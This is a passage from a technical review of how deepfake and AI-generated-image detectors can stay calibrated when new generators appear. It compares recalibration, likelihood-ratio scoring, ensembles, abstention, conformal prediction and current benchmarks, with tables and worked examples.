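Yang and colleagues propose a simpler rule than Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the logit and leaves the slope at 1. They justify it with Bayes' rule. For an image x, let old(x) be how frequently images like it occur among the fakes used in training, and real(x) how frequently they occur among real images. If training has succeeded completely, the detector's logit is the logarithm of the odds that x is fake:

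old logit = ln(old(x) / real(x)) + ln(old odds of a fake)

When a new generator replaces the old one, new(x) takes the place of old(x), and the share of fakes may change too:

correct logit = ln(new(x) / real(x)) + ln(new odds of a fake)

If the real images haven't changed, real(x) cancels when the first equation is subtracted from the second. What remains is the correction:

correct logit − old logit = ln(new(x) / old(x)) + ln(new odds / old odds)

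In general, the correction can't be a constant, because the first term can vary from image to image. Yang and colleagues reduce the correction to one number by assuming that this term is approximately constant across the new generator's fakes. They argue that each generator's images differ from the old ones in a consistent way, for example in texture.

They estimate this number in two ways. With labels, they smooth the logits of the real images and of the fakes into two curves and choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two error rates. They then shift all the logits so that this threshold falls at 0. They use 100 random images from each test set, about 1% of it, and report that as few as 10 gave good results.

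Without labels, the method finds the point around which the logits balance, which in the paper's final formula is the average logit. If real images average −4 and an equal number of new fakes average 0, the overall average is −2, halfway between the two groups. Both main benchmarks in the paper contain equal numbers of real and fake images, which suits this method.

The method would fail badly on a stream where fakes are rare. If 1% of the images were fake, the average logit would be −3.96, almost exactly at the centre of the real images' logits, and the detector would label about half of the real images fake. The method needs no labels, but it needs a sample that is about half fake, which an operator can't ensure without labels.

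### The gains in accuracy

Yang and colleagues applied the constant to nine published detectors on two benchmarks. In the first, the detectors had learned from images made by ProGAN, an older generator, and the test covered 16 generators. In the second, they had learned from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the test covered eight. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Detector | 16 generators: original | With labels | Without labels | 8 generators: original | With labels | Without labels |
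|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 70.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 69.4 | 74.4 | 70.9 |
| FreDect | 64.0 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Fusing | 68.9 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 90.2 | 80.9 |
| LNP | 81.1 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 74.8 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| LGrad | 77.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| UnivFD | 78.4 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| RINE | 86.8 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 81.8 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| AIDE | 92.8 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 88.2 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
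| Effort | 79.4 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 91.4 | 96.6 | 96.3 |

Every average improved, but the averages hide large differences between generators. On the second benchmark, three of the eight generators were Stable Diffusion 1.4, its successor 1.5 and Wukong, on which every detector was already at least 92% accurate. The other five gave very different results for RINE, which uses features from the pretrained network CLIP, and CNNSpot, a plain image network:

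| Generator | RINE: original | With labels | Without labels | CNNSpot: original | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 69.4 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 55.1 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| ADM | 56.7 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| GLIDE | 53.2 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 50.5 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| VQDM | 89.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 50.2 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| BigGAN | 86.2 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

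RINE's result on GLIDE is the best evidence in the paper for recalibration. The detector was barely better than guessing at its usual threshold, but moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 97%, so it must have scored nearly all of GLIDE's fakes above nearly all the real images. Recalibrating CNNSpot with labels did not help on BigGAN, and the method without labels reduced accuracy to 38%. Since half the images were fake, accuracy below 50% means that more real images than fakes scored above the new threshold. Recalibration could not correct this ranking, because adding a constant to every score leaves their order unchanged.

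The version of CNNSpot trained on ProGAN shows the same difference within one detector. With labels, its accuracy rose from 87% to 96% on StyleGAN2, a generator of the same type as ProGAN. It rose from 51% to 67% on Midjourney and from 51% to 52% on DALL·E 2.

Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on Chameleon, a collection of about 11,000 fakes that people had mistaken for photographs and nearly 15,000 real photographs. The detectors' original accuracy was between 57% and 63%, and labelling every image real would give about 58%. With the constant, no detector exceeded 68%, and three of the nine got worse when the researchers estimated the constant without labels. The researchers attribute these results to heavy overlap between the logits of real and fake images, which they say simple threshold adjustments may not overcome.

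All these results are accuracies, and the paper doesn't measure ECE or any other calibration error, despite the word "calibrated" in its title. Adding 2 to every logit has the same effect on accuracy as lowering the threshold from 0 to −2. The gains show that the detectors ranked images better than their original accuracy suggested, but they don't show that 90% of the images with a corrected score of 0.9 are fake.

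Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the constant by minimising cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. On CNNSpot, this gave lower accuracy than their own method. Accurate probabilities and accurate verdicts can therefore require different constants, and the researchers chose theirs for accurate verdicts.

### Can old and new fakes differ by a constant factor?

The assumption behind the constant is very restrictive if taken literally. It requires every kind of image the new generator produces to be k times as frequent among the new fakes as among the old ones. The frequencies of the new fakes must add up to 1, so the same kinds of image must make up 1/k of the old fakes. The new generator can produce only kinds of image that the old one already produced, because the ratio would be infinite for any image with a feature that no old fake had. Midjourney's pictures are not a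 subset of ProGAN's, so the assumption can't be exactly true for the generators that matter most.

Even where it is exactly true, the constant is correct for only part of the range. The detector from the worked example in the previous section scored 450 of 500 real images around 0.1 and the other 50 around 0.9, and did the reverse for old fakes. If all 500 new fakes resemble the tenth of old fakes that scored 0.1, the factor is 10 and the constant is ln 10, or 2.3. Adding it to −2.2, the logit of the original 0.1 score, gives a logit of 0.1, or a probability of 53%. This is correct, since the lower band now holds 500 fakes and 450 real images. But the upper band now contains only real images, and the constant raises their score from 0.9 to 0.99.

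The correction can still work as an approximation because a verdict depends only on which side of the threshold an image falls. Suppose the logits of real images follow a bell curve centred on −4 and those of old fakes follow one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 2.83. These values make the original scores calibrated when half the images are fake. Now suppose a new generator's fakes have logits centred on 0 with the same spread. The AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.84, and at the old threshold of 0 the detector classifies 92% of real images correctly but only half of the fakes. The best threshold is now −2, halfway between the two centres. Adding 2 to every logit and keeping the threshold at 0 has the same effect as moving the threshold to −2, and it raises average accuracy from 71% to 76%.

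The probabilities need more than this. The two curves are now half as far apart as before, so each step in the logit is half as strong as evidence. The correct rule is Platt scaling with a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 1:

| Logit | Original score | Score with constant added | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
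| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The constant halves ECE, from about 0.20 to 0.10, and puts every score on the side of the threshold that gives the best verdict. But the scores are still too extreme, and the score in the last row was correct until the constant changed it. Biswas found the same kind of remaining error in real detectors, largest where AUC was lowest. The constant may therefore be enough for someone who needs only a verdict, but reading the score as a probability requires at least a slope as well.

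The correction can also vary from one image to the next. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, train a small network that adjusts the detector's logit according to a numerical description of the face in the image. Two faces with the same original score can then receive different corrected scores, so the method can change the ranking. They report better overall accuracy, smaller differences in error rates between demographic groups, and accuracy above chance on generators the detector had not seen. But the network has many more parameters to fit than Platt scaling, so part of the advantage of needing few labels is lost.

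### Reading the output as a likelihood ratio

The Siena study does test the quality of the probabilities. Dimitri and colleagues measured the log-likelihood-ratio cost, a standard measure in speaker recognition. It treats the detector's output as a likelihood ratio (LR) and penalises ratios that favour the wrong answer:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over real images]

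A perfect detector has a cost of 0, and one that always returns a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, has a cost of 1. For a fake, a ratio of 9 adds 0.15 to the average and a ratio of 1/9 adds 3.3, so confident errors raise the cost sharply. The formula gives fakes and real images equal weight, so the result does not depend on their proportions in the test set.

The researchers tested three recalibration rules on images from the generators in the detector's training data, and then on faces from Bing's image generator, which the detector had never seen. For each test they fitted the rules on one set of images and evaluated them on another:

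| | Cost, known generators | Balanced accuracy | Cost, Bing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.71 | 71% | 4.22 | 62% |
| Logistic (Platt) | 0.57 | 86% | 0.91 | 68% |
| Beta | 0.58 | 86% | 0.91 | 67% |
| Isotonic | 0.58 | 85% | 0.85 | 71% |

On Bing's images, the original scores were much worse than no evidence. Recalibration removed most of that cost by making the scores less confident. The remaining cost of 0.85 to 0.91 is close to 1, the value for no evidence, so the corrected ratios carried little information about which faces were fake, as expected from a detector whose AUC on these images was 0.76. The Bing test was also small, with a few hundred real and fake faces in each set, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

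They suggest that when a new generator appears, recalibrating on new data may be enough, without retraining. But the calibration set in both tests included output from the generator being tested, and in the Bing test it consisted of images from Bing. An operator who doesn't yet know that a new generator is in use would have a calibration set that lacks its output.

Biswas's frozen calibrator provides that comparison. Xception had nearly the same AUC, between 0.80 and 0.82, on three generators, of which only inswap was among those used to fit the calibrator:

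| Generator | Used to fit the calibrator | AUC | Raw ECE | ECE with frozen calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inswap | yes | 0.815 | 0.158 | 0.074 |
| facevid2vid | no | 0.822 | 0.134 | 0.097 |
| fomm | no | 0.801 | 0.156 | 0.134 |

The calibrator removed about half of the error for inswap, which was in the calibration set, but only 28% for facevid2vid and 14% for fomm, which were not. Three generators are too few to establish a rule, and the latter two also animate a face, whereas inswap replaces it. Still, the results suggest that the content of the calibration set matters even when the detector ranks the fakes equally well.

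Forensic scientists have built the same approach into a complete procedure. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* uses the Capsule detector and FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos. The procedure fits one smooth curve to the scores of real images and another to the scores of fakes. An image's likelihood ratio is the height of the fake curve at its score divided by the height of the real curve. The procedure also caps the ratio at both ends, however extreme the score, because the curves rest on very few examples there. The limits are −2.36 and 1.99 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, which correspond to ratios of about 1/230 and 98.

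On test images from the same collection, the cost fell from 0.29 to 0.16. On five other collections, the AUC was between 0.62 and 0.78, compared with 0.99 when the researchers selected the detector. The AUC would have stayed the same if the two curves had kept their shape on the new collections, so at least some of the ratios must have been wrong there. The caps limit the size of such errors but don't correct them.

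### Changing the training

Recalibration leaves the detector unchanged. Other researchers try to make the scores more reliable during training, often with an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. If five networks give an image scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their disagreement produces a cautious average of 0.59.

Running five full networks takes a lot of computation. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to fit several smaller networks inside a single one, so that one pass produces several predictions to average. On general image-recognition tasks, they report that this matched ordinary ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift. Jin and colleagues applied the technique to deepfake detectors in 2025. According to Biswas, they report ECE on standard benchmarks but treat calibration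 as something to improve on a fixed test set, and do not track it across generators that a detector handles well or badly.

Averaging the scores of several networks can help only if the networks disagree about the items they get wrong. Networks trained on the same fakes may all miss fakes from a new generator.

*Robust Audio Deepfake Detection using Ensemble Confidence Calibration*, by Kwok, Truong and Yip, addresses a related problem in detecting fake speech. When a few networks in an ensemble are confidently wrong about an unfamiliar recording, their large logits can dominate the average. The researchers therefore added a third output to each network's "real" and "fake", for input unlike anything in the training data. They trained each network to assign artificial sound features, drawn from a different distribution, to this output. They expected this to shrink the logits for unfamiliar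 recordings, so that a network that was unsure about a recording would have less influence on the average.

Five copies of the detector were trained on speech from a 2019 competition and tested on recordings from the 2021 edition, many of which had gone through audio compression. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings, was 2.66% for an ordinary average of five networks and 2.03% for the new version.

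Most of that gain came from better individual networks. With the new training, a single network's rate fell from 3.52% to 2.90%. If averaging had still cut the rate by 24%, as it did before, the ensemble would have reached 2.19%. Only the remaining 0.16 points, about a quarter of the total gain, can be due to combining the networks better.

The equal error rate, like AUC, depends only on the ranking, so the study does not show that the scores became better probabilities. It does suggest another use for calibration, because rescaling the logits of several detectors before averaging them can change how the averaged scores rank the samples.

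*Divide and Conquer*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes networks' overconfidence to the content of a picture masking the traces of manipulation. Its method separates the two kinds of evidence and treats conflict between them as a source of uncertainty.

### Getting labelled fakes in time

The main objection to recalibration is that the best results in these studies come from labelled examples of the generator under test, which a deployed tool seldom has for a newly released generator. Yang and colleagues drew their 100 images from the test data itself, but an operator cannot sample images that have not yet been uploaded.

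Supporters can reply that vendors don't have to wait for labelled fakes to turn up. When a company releases a generator to the public, a detector's vendor can use it that same day to make a few hundred images that are certain to be fake, and the vendor already has real ones. Each vendor would have to fit its own rule, because detectors trained on the same data can shift in different ways, but fitting is quick. Yang and colleagues' labelled method took less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor.

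This is a good answer for well-known public generators, but it assumes that the vendor's fakes resemble the ones people will circulate. The Siena detector was 96% accurate on test images from its own collection. When Dimitri and colleagues collected images from the same four generators elsewhere, possibly made with different settings, its balanced accuracy was only 71%. Differences in the real images may explain part of the drop. Even so, a vendor who uses a generator's default settings could fit a recalibration rule that doesn't suit the images users make with other settings, prompts or editing tools.

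The vendor must also choose which rule to apply to each file, which is difficult because it can seldom tell which generator made the file. In the worked example with two bands, a score of 0.1 meant a 10% chance of a fake for the familiar generator and 50% for the new one. If each produces half of the fakes in a stream, the correct probability for that score is 36%. A vendor can fit a single rule to such a mixture, but the rule will be accurate only while the mixture stays the same. If the new generator's share of the fakes grows, 36% will be too low, even though the vendor has labelled examples from both generators.

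Recalibrating for private and modified generators is even harder. A fraud group may alter an open model and never publish it, so the vendor has no samples until investigators identify some of its output. Yang and colleagues' method, which needs no labels, could in principle use the suspicious files directly, but in fraud screening fakes are usually far too rare for the average logit to fall between the real and fake groups.

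## The view that a detector should withhold scores it cannot support

Some researchers accept that nobody can guarantee calibration on every generator. They want a detector to identify the items it can't assess and return "cannot tell" instead of a score, which is known as abstention. Abstention should need only a sign that the detector can't assess an item, whereas recalibration needs examples of a new generator's output.

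The argument for withholding unsupported scores is that a wrong label can do more harm than no label. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* that a platform lends a fabricated image credibility by labelling it authentic, but only leaves it unlabelled by abstaining. Some doubtful cases may also never be resolved. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that more training data can narrow the gaps in what a detector has learned, but that real and synthetic speech also overlap under realistic conditions. Every detector will make some errors on recordings that could be either.

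### Coverage and risk

A detector can answer only when its confidence in an item reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of items it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower risk. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk across those levels, so a lower AURC is better.

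Suppose a detector gets three of ten images wrong. The benefit of abstaining depends on where the three errors fall when the images are ranked from most to least confident:

| Ranks of the three errors | Risk at 40% coverage | Risk at 70% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.06 |
| 5, 8, 10 | 0% | 14% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Random (average) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |
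| 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 43% | 30% | 0.63 |

If confidence is unrelated to errors, AURC equals the overall error rate. If the detector is most confident when it is wrong, abstaining raises the error rate of the remaining answers.

Like AUC, the curve depends on how the scores rank the items, not on the scores' values, so it does not measure calibration, and temperature scaling does not change it.

### Confidence from inside the network

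*Post-hoc Selective Classification for Reliable Synthetic Image Detection* (Zheng and Seidman, 2026) presents ReSIDe, a method for making an existing image detector abstain without retraining it. Zheng and Seidman developed it at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. They trained two networks, ResNet50 and Swin-T, on real images and on fakes from two generators, ADM and BigGAN. They tested the networks on similar images and on six other sets that each differed from the training images in one respect.

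On familiar material, the networks misclassified 2.4% and 1.5% of images. In a test with fakes from four generators they had not seen, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, the error rates were 48.5% and 46.7%. The real images were of the same kind as before, so if they made up half the set, ResNet50 must have labeled more than 90% of the new fakes as real.

Zheng and Seidman tried six standard confidence measures, all calculated from the network's final output. These networks produce one logit for "real" and another for "fake". With only two labels, five of the six measures rank images identically, because each rises with the gap between the two logits. The table shows how one of them, the probability of the chosen label, performed on ResNet50:

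| Test images | Error rate | AURC, ordinary confidence | AURC, ReSIDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.495 | 0.728 | 0.241 |
| Altered to fool the detector | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.345 |
| Low resolution | 0.500 | 0.382 | 0.361 |
| JPEG-compressed | 0.478 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| New generators | 0.485 | 0.368 | 0.363 |
| New subjects | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Even mixture of all six and familiar images | 0.362 | 0.356 | 0.200 |

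On blurred images, using ordinary confidence to choose which verdicts to withhold was much worse than choosing at random. Wrong verdicts generally had higher confidence than right ones, so raising the threshold removed the right ones first. On the mixture, which is closer to what a deployed detector would receive, ordinary confidence was barely better than chance.

ReSIDe draws extra information from the network's earlier layers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numerical features, and the network computes its final logits from only the last list. For each layer, ReSIDe sorts the features of the training images into a few clusters, without using the labels, and records the centre of each cluster. ResNet50 has 16 such layers, with two to five clusters in each. ReSIDe then uses the similarity between a new image's features and each centre in place of a logit, and converts these similarities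 into a confidence value with the usual formula. The value is high if the image is close to one centre and far from the others, and low if it is about equally close to all of them.

ResNet50 thus yields 17 confidence values, 16 from the layers and one from the final output. ReSIDe adds them up with a weight for each:

confidence = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₇s₁₇

To choose the weights, Zheng and Seidman used labelled validation images. They compared images that the detector had classified correctly with images it had misclassified, and gave each pair a penalty:

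penalty = ln(1 + e^(confidence of the misclassified image − confidence of the correct one))

The penalty is 0.13 if the correctly classified image is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. The researchers prove that reducing the average penalty also reduces an upper limit on AURC for the validation images. The whole procedure adds about 5% to the detector's time per image.

The largest improvement was a 70% reduction in AURC, on blurred images. On new generators, the reduction was at most 1.5% for ResNet50 and 8.3% for Swin-T. Zheng and Seidman fitted the weights for this test on fakes from GLIDE and VQDM, because an operator would not have samples from future generators. A likely reason for the smaller gains is that blurred images resemble one another, while each generator departs from the training material in its own way. The four test generators date from 2022, so the study doesn't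 show how well ReSIDe would work on current ones.

The result on the mixture is more encouraging, since a single set of weights cut AURC by 44%. But error rates within the mixture ranged from 2% to 50%, so some of this gain may come from answering familiar images before degraded ones. That ordering is useful to an operator, but a method can produce it without identifying which of a new generator's images the detector has misclassified.

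The paper also reports a far better result on new generators for a rival measure called pNorm, with an AURC of 0.154 on ResNet50. This is close to the lowest possible value at that error rate, about 0.14, but it is probably an artefact. pNorm subtracts the average of an image's logits and divides by their overall size. If two logits differ by d, the subtraction leaves d/2 and −d/2, and the division then gives the same two values for every image. If the researchers applied pNorm as they describe it, all images received the same confidence score, and their ranking depended on rounding or on the order in which the program stored them. If the real images were stored first, a detector that called nearly everything real would seem to rank its errors almost perfectly.

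### Monitoring a batch of scores

Biswas looks for the warning sign in a group of scores, using entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Kose and colleagues applied to their Bayesian networks:

entropy = −score × ln(score) − (1 − score) × ln(1 − score)

Entropy falls from 0.693 at a score of 0.5 to 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.056 at 0.99. For a single frame, entropy gives no more information than ordinary confidence, because both depend only on how far the score is from 0.5. Biswas therefore used the average entropy over all the frames in a batch from one generator, an average that requires no labels.

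On Xception, the frozen calibrator left 14 of the 21 generators with a calibration error above 0.1. Average entropy separated these from the other seven with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, which means that it misordered only one of the 98 possible pairs with one generator from each group. An operator could have used the monitor to withhold scores for almost exactly the right generators.

Biswas tested the frozen calibrator only on Xception, so the figure of 0.99 applies to that detector alone. For the other two, the study reports how closely each signal followed AUC. The table gives the correlations over 20 generators, including those for a rival signal, the distance between a batch's scores and the scores of a familiar reference batch:

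| Detector | Average entropy and AUC | Distance from reference and AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | −0.84 | +0.96 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| CLIP transformer | −0.95 | −0.94 |

For all three detectors (Xception, EfficientNet and CLIP), entropy was higher on generators where the detector was weaker, though the correlation was weak for EfficientNet. Distance from the reference batch was a better signal than entropy for Xception, but the relationship reversed for the other two, so a rule tuned on Xception would accept their scores on the wrong generators. The CLIP detector had a different reference batch, which may explain part of its reversal, but this can't explain EfficientNet's because it had the same reference batch as Xception.

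An entropy monitor can also miss a loss of calibration completely. In the worked example with two bands of scores, a new generator's fakes scored around 0.1 instead of around 0.9. These scores have the same entropy, so the batch average would not change while calibration error rose from zero to 0.40. The monitor works only when unfamiliar fakes get scores that are less extreme as well as wrong. In the experiment by Kose and colleagues, ResNet18 made confident errors on FaceSwap, which shows that a real detector can come close to this failure.

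Biswas then used the signals to decide which frames to answer. Entropy and distance rank whole batches, while ordinary confidence ranks individual frames:

| Detector | Error rate without abstention | AURC, confidence | AURC, batch entropy | AURC, distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.334 | 0.221 | 0.222 | 0.194 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.470 | 0.385 | 0.354 | 0.532 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.252 | 0.106 | 0.159 | 0.356 |

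Batch entropy beat ordinary confidence only on EfficientNet, the weakest of the three detectors. Another batch signal, the spread of the scores, did slightly better than confidence on Xception, with an AURC of 0.212. When the detector answered only the 40% of frames that this signal ranked most trustworthy, 15% of the answers were wrong, compared with 21% when confidence was used to rank the frames. But on EfficientNet, Biswas had to reverse the signal, and an operator with a new detector would not know in advance which direction to use.

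All these tests require frames that have already been sorted by generator. Biswas's batches averaged about 28,000 frames on Xception. A platform might approximate them by grouping uploads from one account or campaign, but these groups could mix several generators with real footage. A member of the public who uploads one photograph provides a batch of one, for which entropy adds no information to the confidence score. A single video contains many frames, but they show one scene and are probably all real or all fake, and Biswas did not test batches of that kind.

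### Signals that work on one file

An ensemble of detectors can provide a warning for a single file, because its members may disagree. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, examined whether disagreement helps to choose which files to send to human reviewers. They start from an identity:

entropy of the average score = average entropy of the members' scores + disagreement

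When two detectors both score a file 0.5, their disagreement is zero, and when one scores it 0.9 and the other 0.1, their disagreement is 0.368. The average score is 0.5 in both cases and its entropy is 0.693, so entropy is enough to flag both files.

In simulations by Bernardino and Aparicio where reviewers could check 10% of files, the share of the ensemble's errors found was 13 to 65 percentage points lower when files were ranked by disagreement alone than when they were ranked by entropy. The best alternative ranking they tried improved on entropy by at most 3.7 points. The simulations used no trained detectors and left out systematic errors shared by all the ensemble's members, which a new generator may cause. If all the members made the same confident error, both entropy and disagreement would be low.

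Hashmi and colleagues change the question to one a tool can answer for a single image. Their tool either certifies an image as authentic or abstains because a known generator could have made it, and it never labels an image fake. *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content* (2025), an earlier version of the work, calls the images on which the tool abstains "plausibly deniable".

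The tool runs a generator backwards to find an input that would produce the image, then runs it forwards and compares the result with the original. Generators tend to reproduce their own images more faithfully than real photographs. For each known generator, the researchers set a threshold that at most 1% of its own images would pass, and the tool certifies an image as real only if it passes the threshold for every generator. Ordinary detectors do badly when only 1% of fakes are allowed to pass. OmniAID was 93% accurate at its usual threshold but could certify almost no real images under that limit.

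The 1% limit covers only generators that the researchers have and can run backwards. If a fake comes from a private or modified generator that none of the known ones can imitate, the tool may certify it as authentic. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Each certificate names the generators tested and the date, and when a new generator becomes available, the operator can recheck old certificates and revoke those that no longer hold.

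Each added generator also leaves fewer images that can be certified. The researchers collected 3,000 images from Reddit and measured how well one generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, could reproduce them. Of these, 37.2% passed the threshold calibrated for a 2022 generator, but only 1.8% to 2.6% passed the thresholds for 2024 generators. They applied every threshold to the same scores, so the drop reflects stricter thresholds, not separate attempts to reproduce each image. The collection included AI art, so the percentages are not shares of genuine photographs. The check takes about 12 seconds per image for each generator, which is too slow to screen everything on a platform but fast enough for a newsroom with one disputed picture.

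### What a new generator does to a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction also works on single files. It sets a threshold that is mathematically guaranteed to limit the error rate, provided that new data resemble the data used to set the threshold. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies it to AI-written text by calibrating on human-written texts alone, and the same steps work for images.

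Suppose an operator wants to flag at most 5% of real photographs. The operator runs the detector on 999 real photographs, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. The score of a new real photograph from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. Fifty of these are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however good or bad the detector is.

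*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), which screens chest X-rays for generated images, expresses the result as a p-value:

p = (1 + number of real images that score at least as high) / (number of real images + 1)

If 9 of the 999 photographs score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.01, which means that about 1% of real images would score this high. It does not mean a 99% chance that the new image is fake, because that probability also depends on the base rate and on how often fakes score this high.

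A new generator does not affect this guarantee, because the calibration uses no fakes. *RealStats* (2026), which also tests images against a reference set of real ones, states the key condition: real test images must come from the same distribution as the reference set. But the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed fakes. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, real images had logits centred on −4, familiar fakes on 4 and new fakes on 0. A threshold that flags 5% of real images would catch 88% of the familiar fakes but only 41% of the new ones.

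An operator can add a second threshold so that at most 5% of fakes pass as real, but this limit does depend on the generator. The detector then rules out "real" if the logit is above 0.66 and "fake" if it is below −0.66. Between these values it can rule out neither, so it abstains. In the bell-curve example, this gives:

| | Called real | No verdict | Called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 88% | 7% | 5% |
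| Familiar fakes | 5% | 7% | 88% |
| New fakes | 41% | 18% | 41% |

The limit of 5% holds for familiar fakes, but the detector labels 41% of new fakes as real. It abstains more often on new fakes than on familiar ones, but still on fewer than one in five. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) warns of the same failure in a tool that identifies which model wrote a text. When the data shifts, the usual guarantee no longer applies in the same way, and the tool may return a single wrong source when it should have abstained.

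Standard conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the data change, a problem that Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) address in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) restore the guarantee by training a second model to recognise inputs on which the original is likely to fail. Like recalibration, their method requires a small labelled sample from the new population.

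*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the classifier's own guesses in place of labels. It derives a minimum rate at which the set of predicted labels will include the true one, which depends on the size of the shift. An operator can compensate for a shift by widening the range of cases that get no verdict, but choosing how far to widen it requires estimating how different the new generator is.

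### The cost of silence

Even a perfect monitor would make the detector withhold some correct verdicts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fakes come from familiar generators, on which the detector is wrong 5% of the time, and 100 come from a new one, on which it is wrong 60% of the time. Without abstention it makes 45 + 60 = 105 errors. If it withholds every verdict on the new generator, coverage is 90% and risk falls from 10.5% to 5%. Users avoid 60 false reassurances but lose 40 correct warnings. The overall coverage of 90% doesn't show that coverage is zero for the new generator, so a vendor would have to report coverage separately for each generator.

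The harm from withholding a score depends on what the user can do next. A newsroom can pass the file to a specialist, whereas someone using a public website may have nobody else to ask. In either case, the vendor can make use of knowing that the detector withheld a score. *Enhancing abnormality identification* (2026) recommends flagging files unlike the training data partly because a run of such flags can show that a detector needs retraining.

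*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's uncertainty as evidence that an image is fake, rather than as a reason to withhold a score. It uses models trained on natural images, which are more uncertain about generated ones. On this view, a detector that abstains on unfamiliar images discards useful evidence. But a real photograph can also be unfamiliar, for example because of an unusual camera or heavy editing, and this method could then call it fake.

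## What benchmarks reveal about calibration on new generators

To choose between these views, an operator would want a benchmark that uses current generators, keeps their output out of the detectors' training data, and compares the detectors' scores with the share of fakes. Existing benchmarks each do part of this. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) compares its own detector, B-Free, with 15 others on images from 27 generators. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 ready-made versions of published detectors on images from 291 generators. For speech, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an international competition. For video, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) uses seven recent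 generators to imitate clips of people speaking in public.

| Benchmark | Media | Newest generators | Unseen in training? | Share of fakes | Main measures | Do these measure calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaro and colleagues | Images | FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | Mostly | Weighted to 50% | AUC, accuracy, ECE, log-likelihood | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Speech | XTTS and others (to 2024) | Yes, but 7 of 16 attacks modify ones in the development data | 80% | Costs at two thresholds, likelihood-ratio cost | Yes |
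| Biswas | Faces | 2024 | 15 of 21 are of an unfamiliar kind | 83% | AUC, ECE | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Images | Midjourney 7, Firefly 4 (2025) | Some | Varies by collection | Accuracy | No |
| Shykula and colleagues | Video | LTX 2.3 (March 2026) | Yes | 90% | AUC, equal error rate | No |

The benchmarks that measure calibration include no generators released after 2024, and those with newer generators measure only accuracy or ranking. The BitMind developers' test on Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 did not measure calibration either.

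Claims that a generator is unseen also need checking. One detector that Ren and colleagues tested had been trained on GenImage, one of their 12 test collections. *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that holding out one dataset is not enough if training includes a related one, such as another version of the Celeb-DF face-swap videos. That study therefore holds out whole families of datasets, and reports the Brier score alongside AUC because AUC does not measure calibration.

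### Good ranking with poor calibration

B-Free is trained on real photographs and on copies of them regenerated by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each copy shows the same scene as its original, so the network can't use subject matter to tell them apart. The training set also includes copies in which Stable Diffusion has replaced one object with another.

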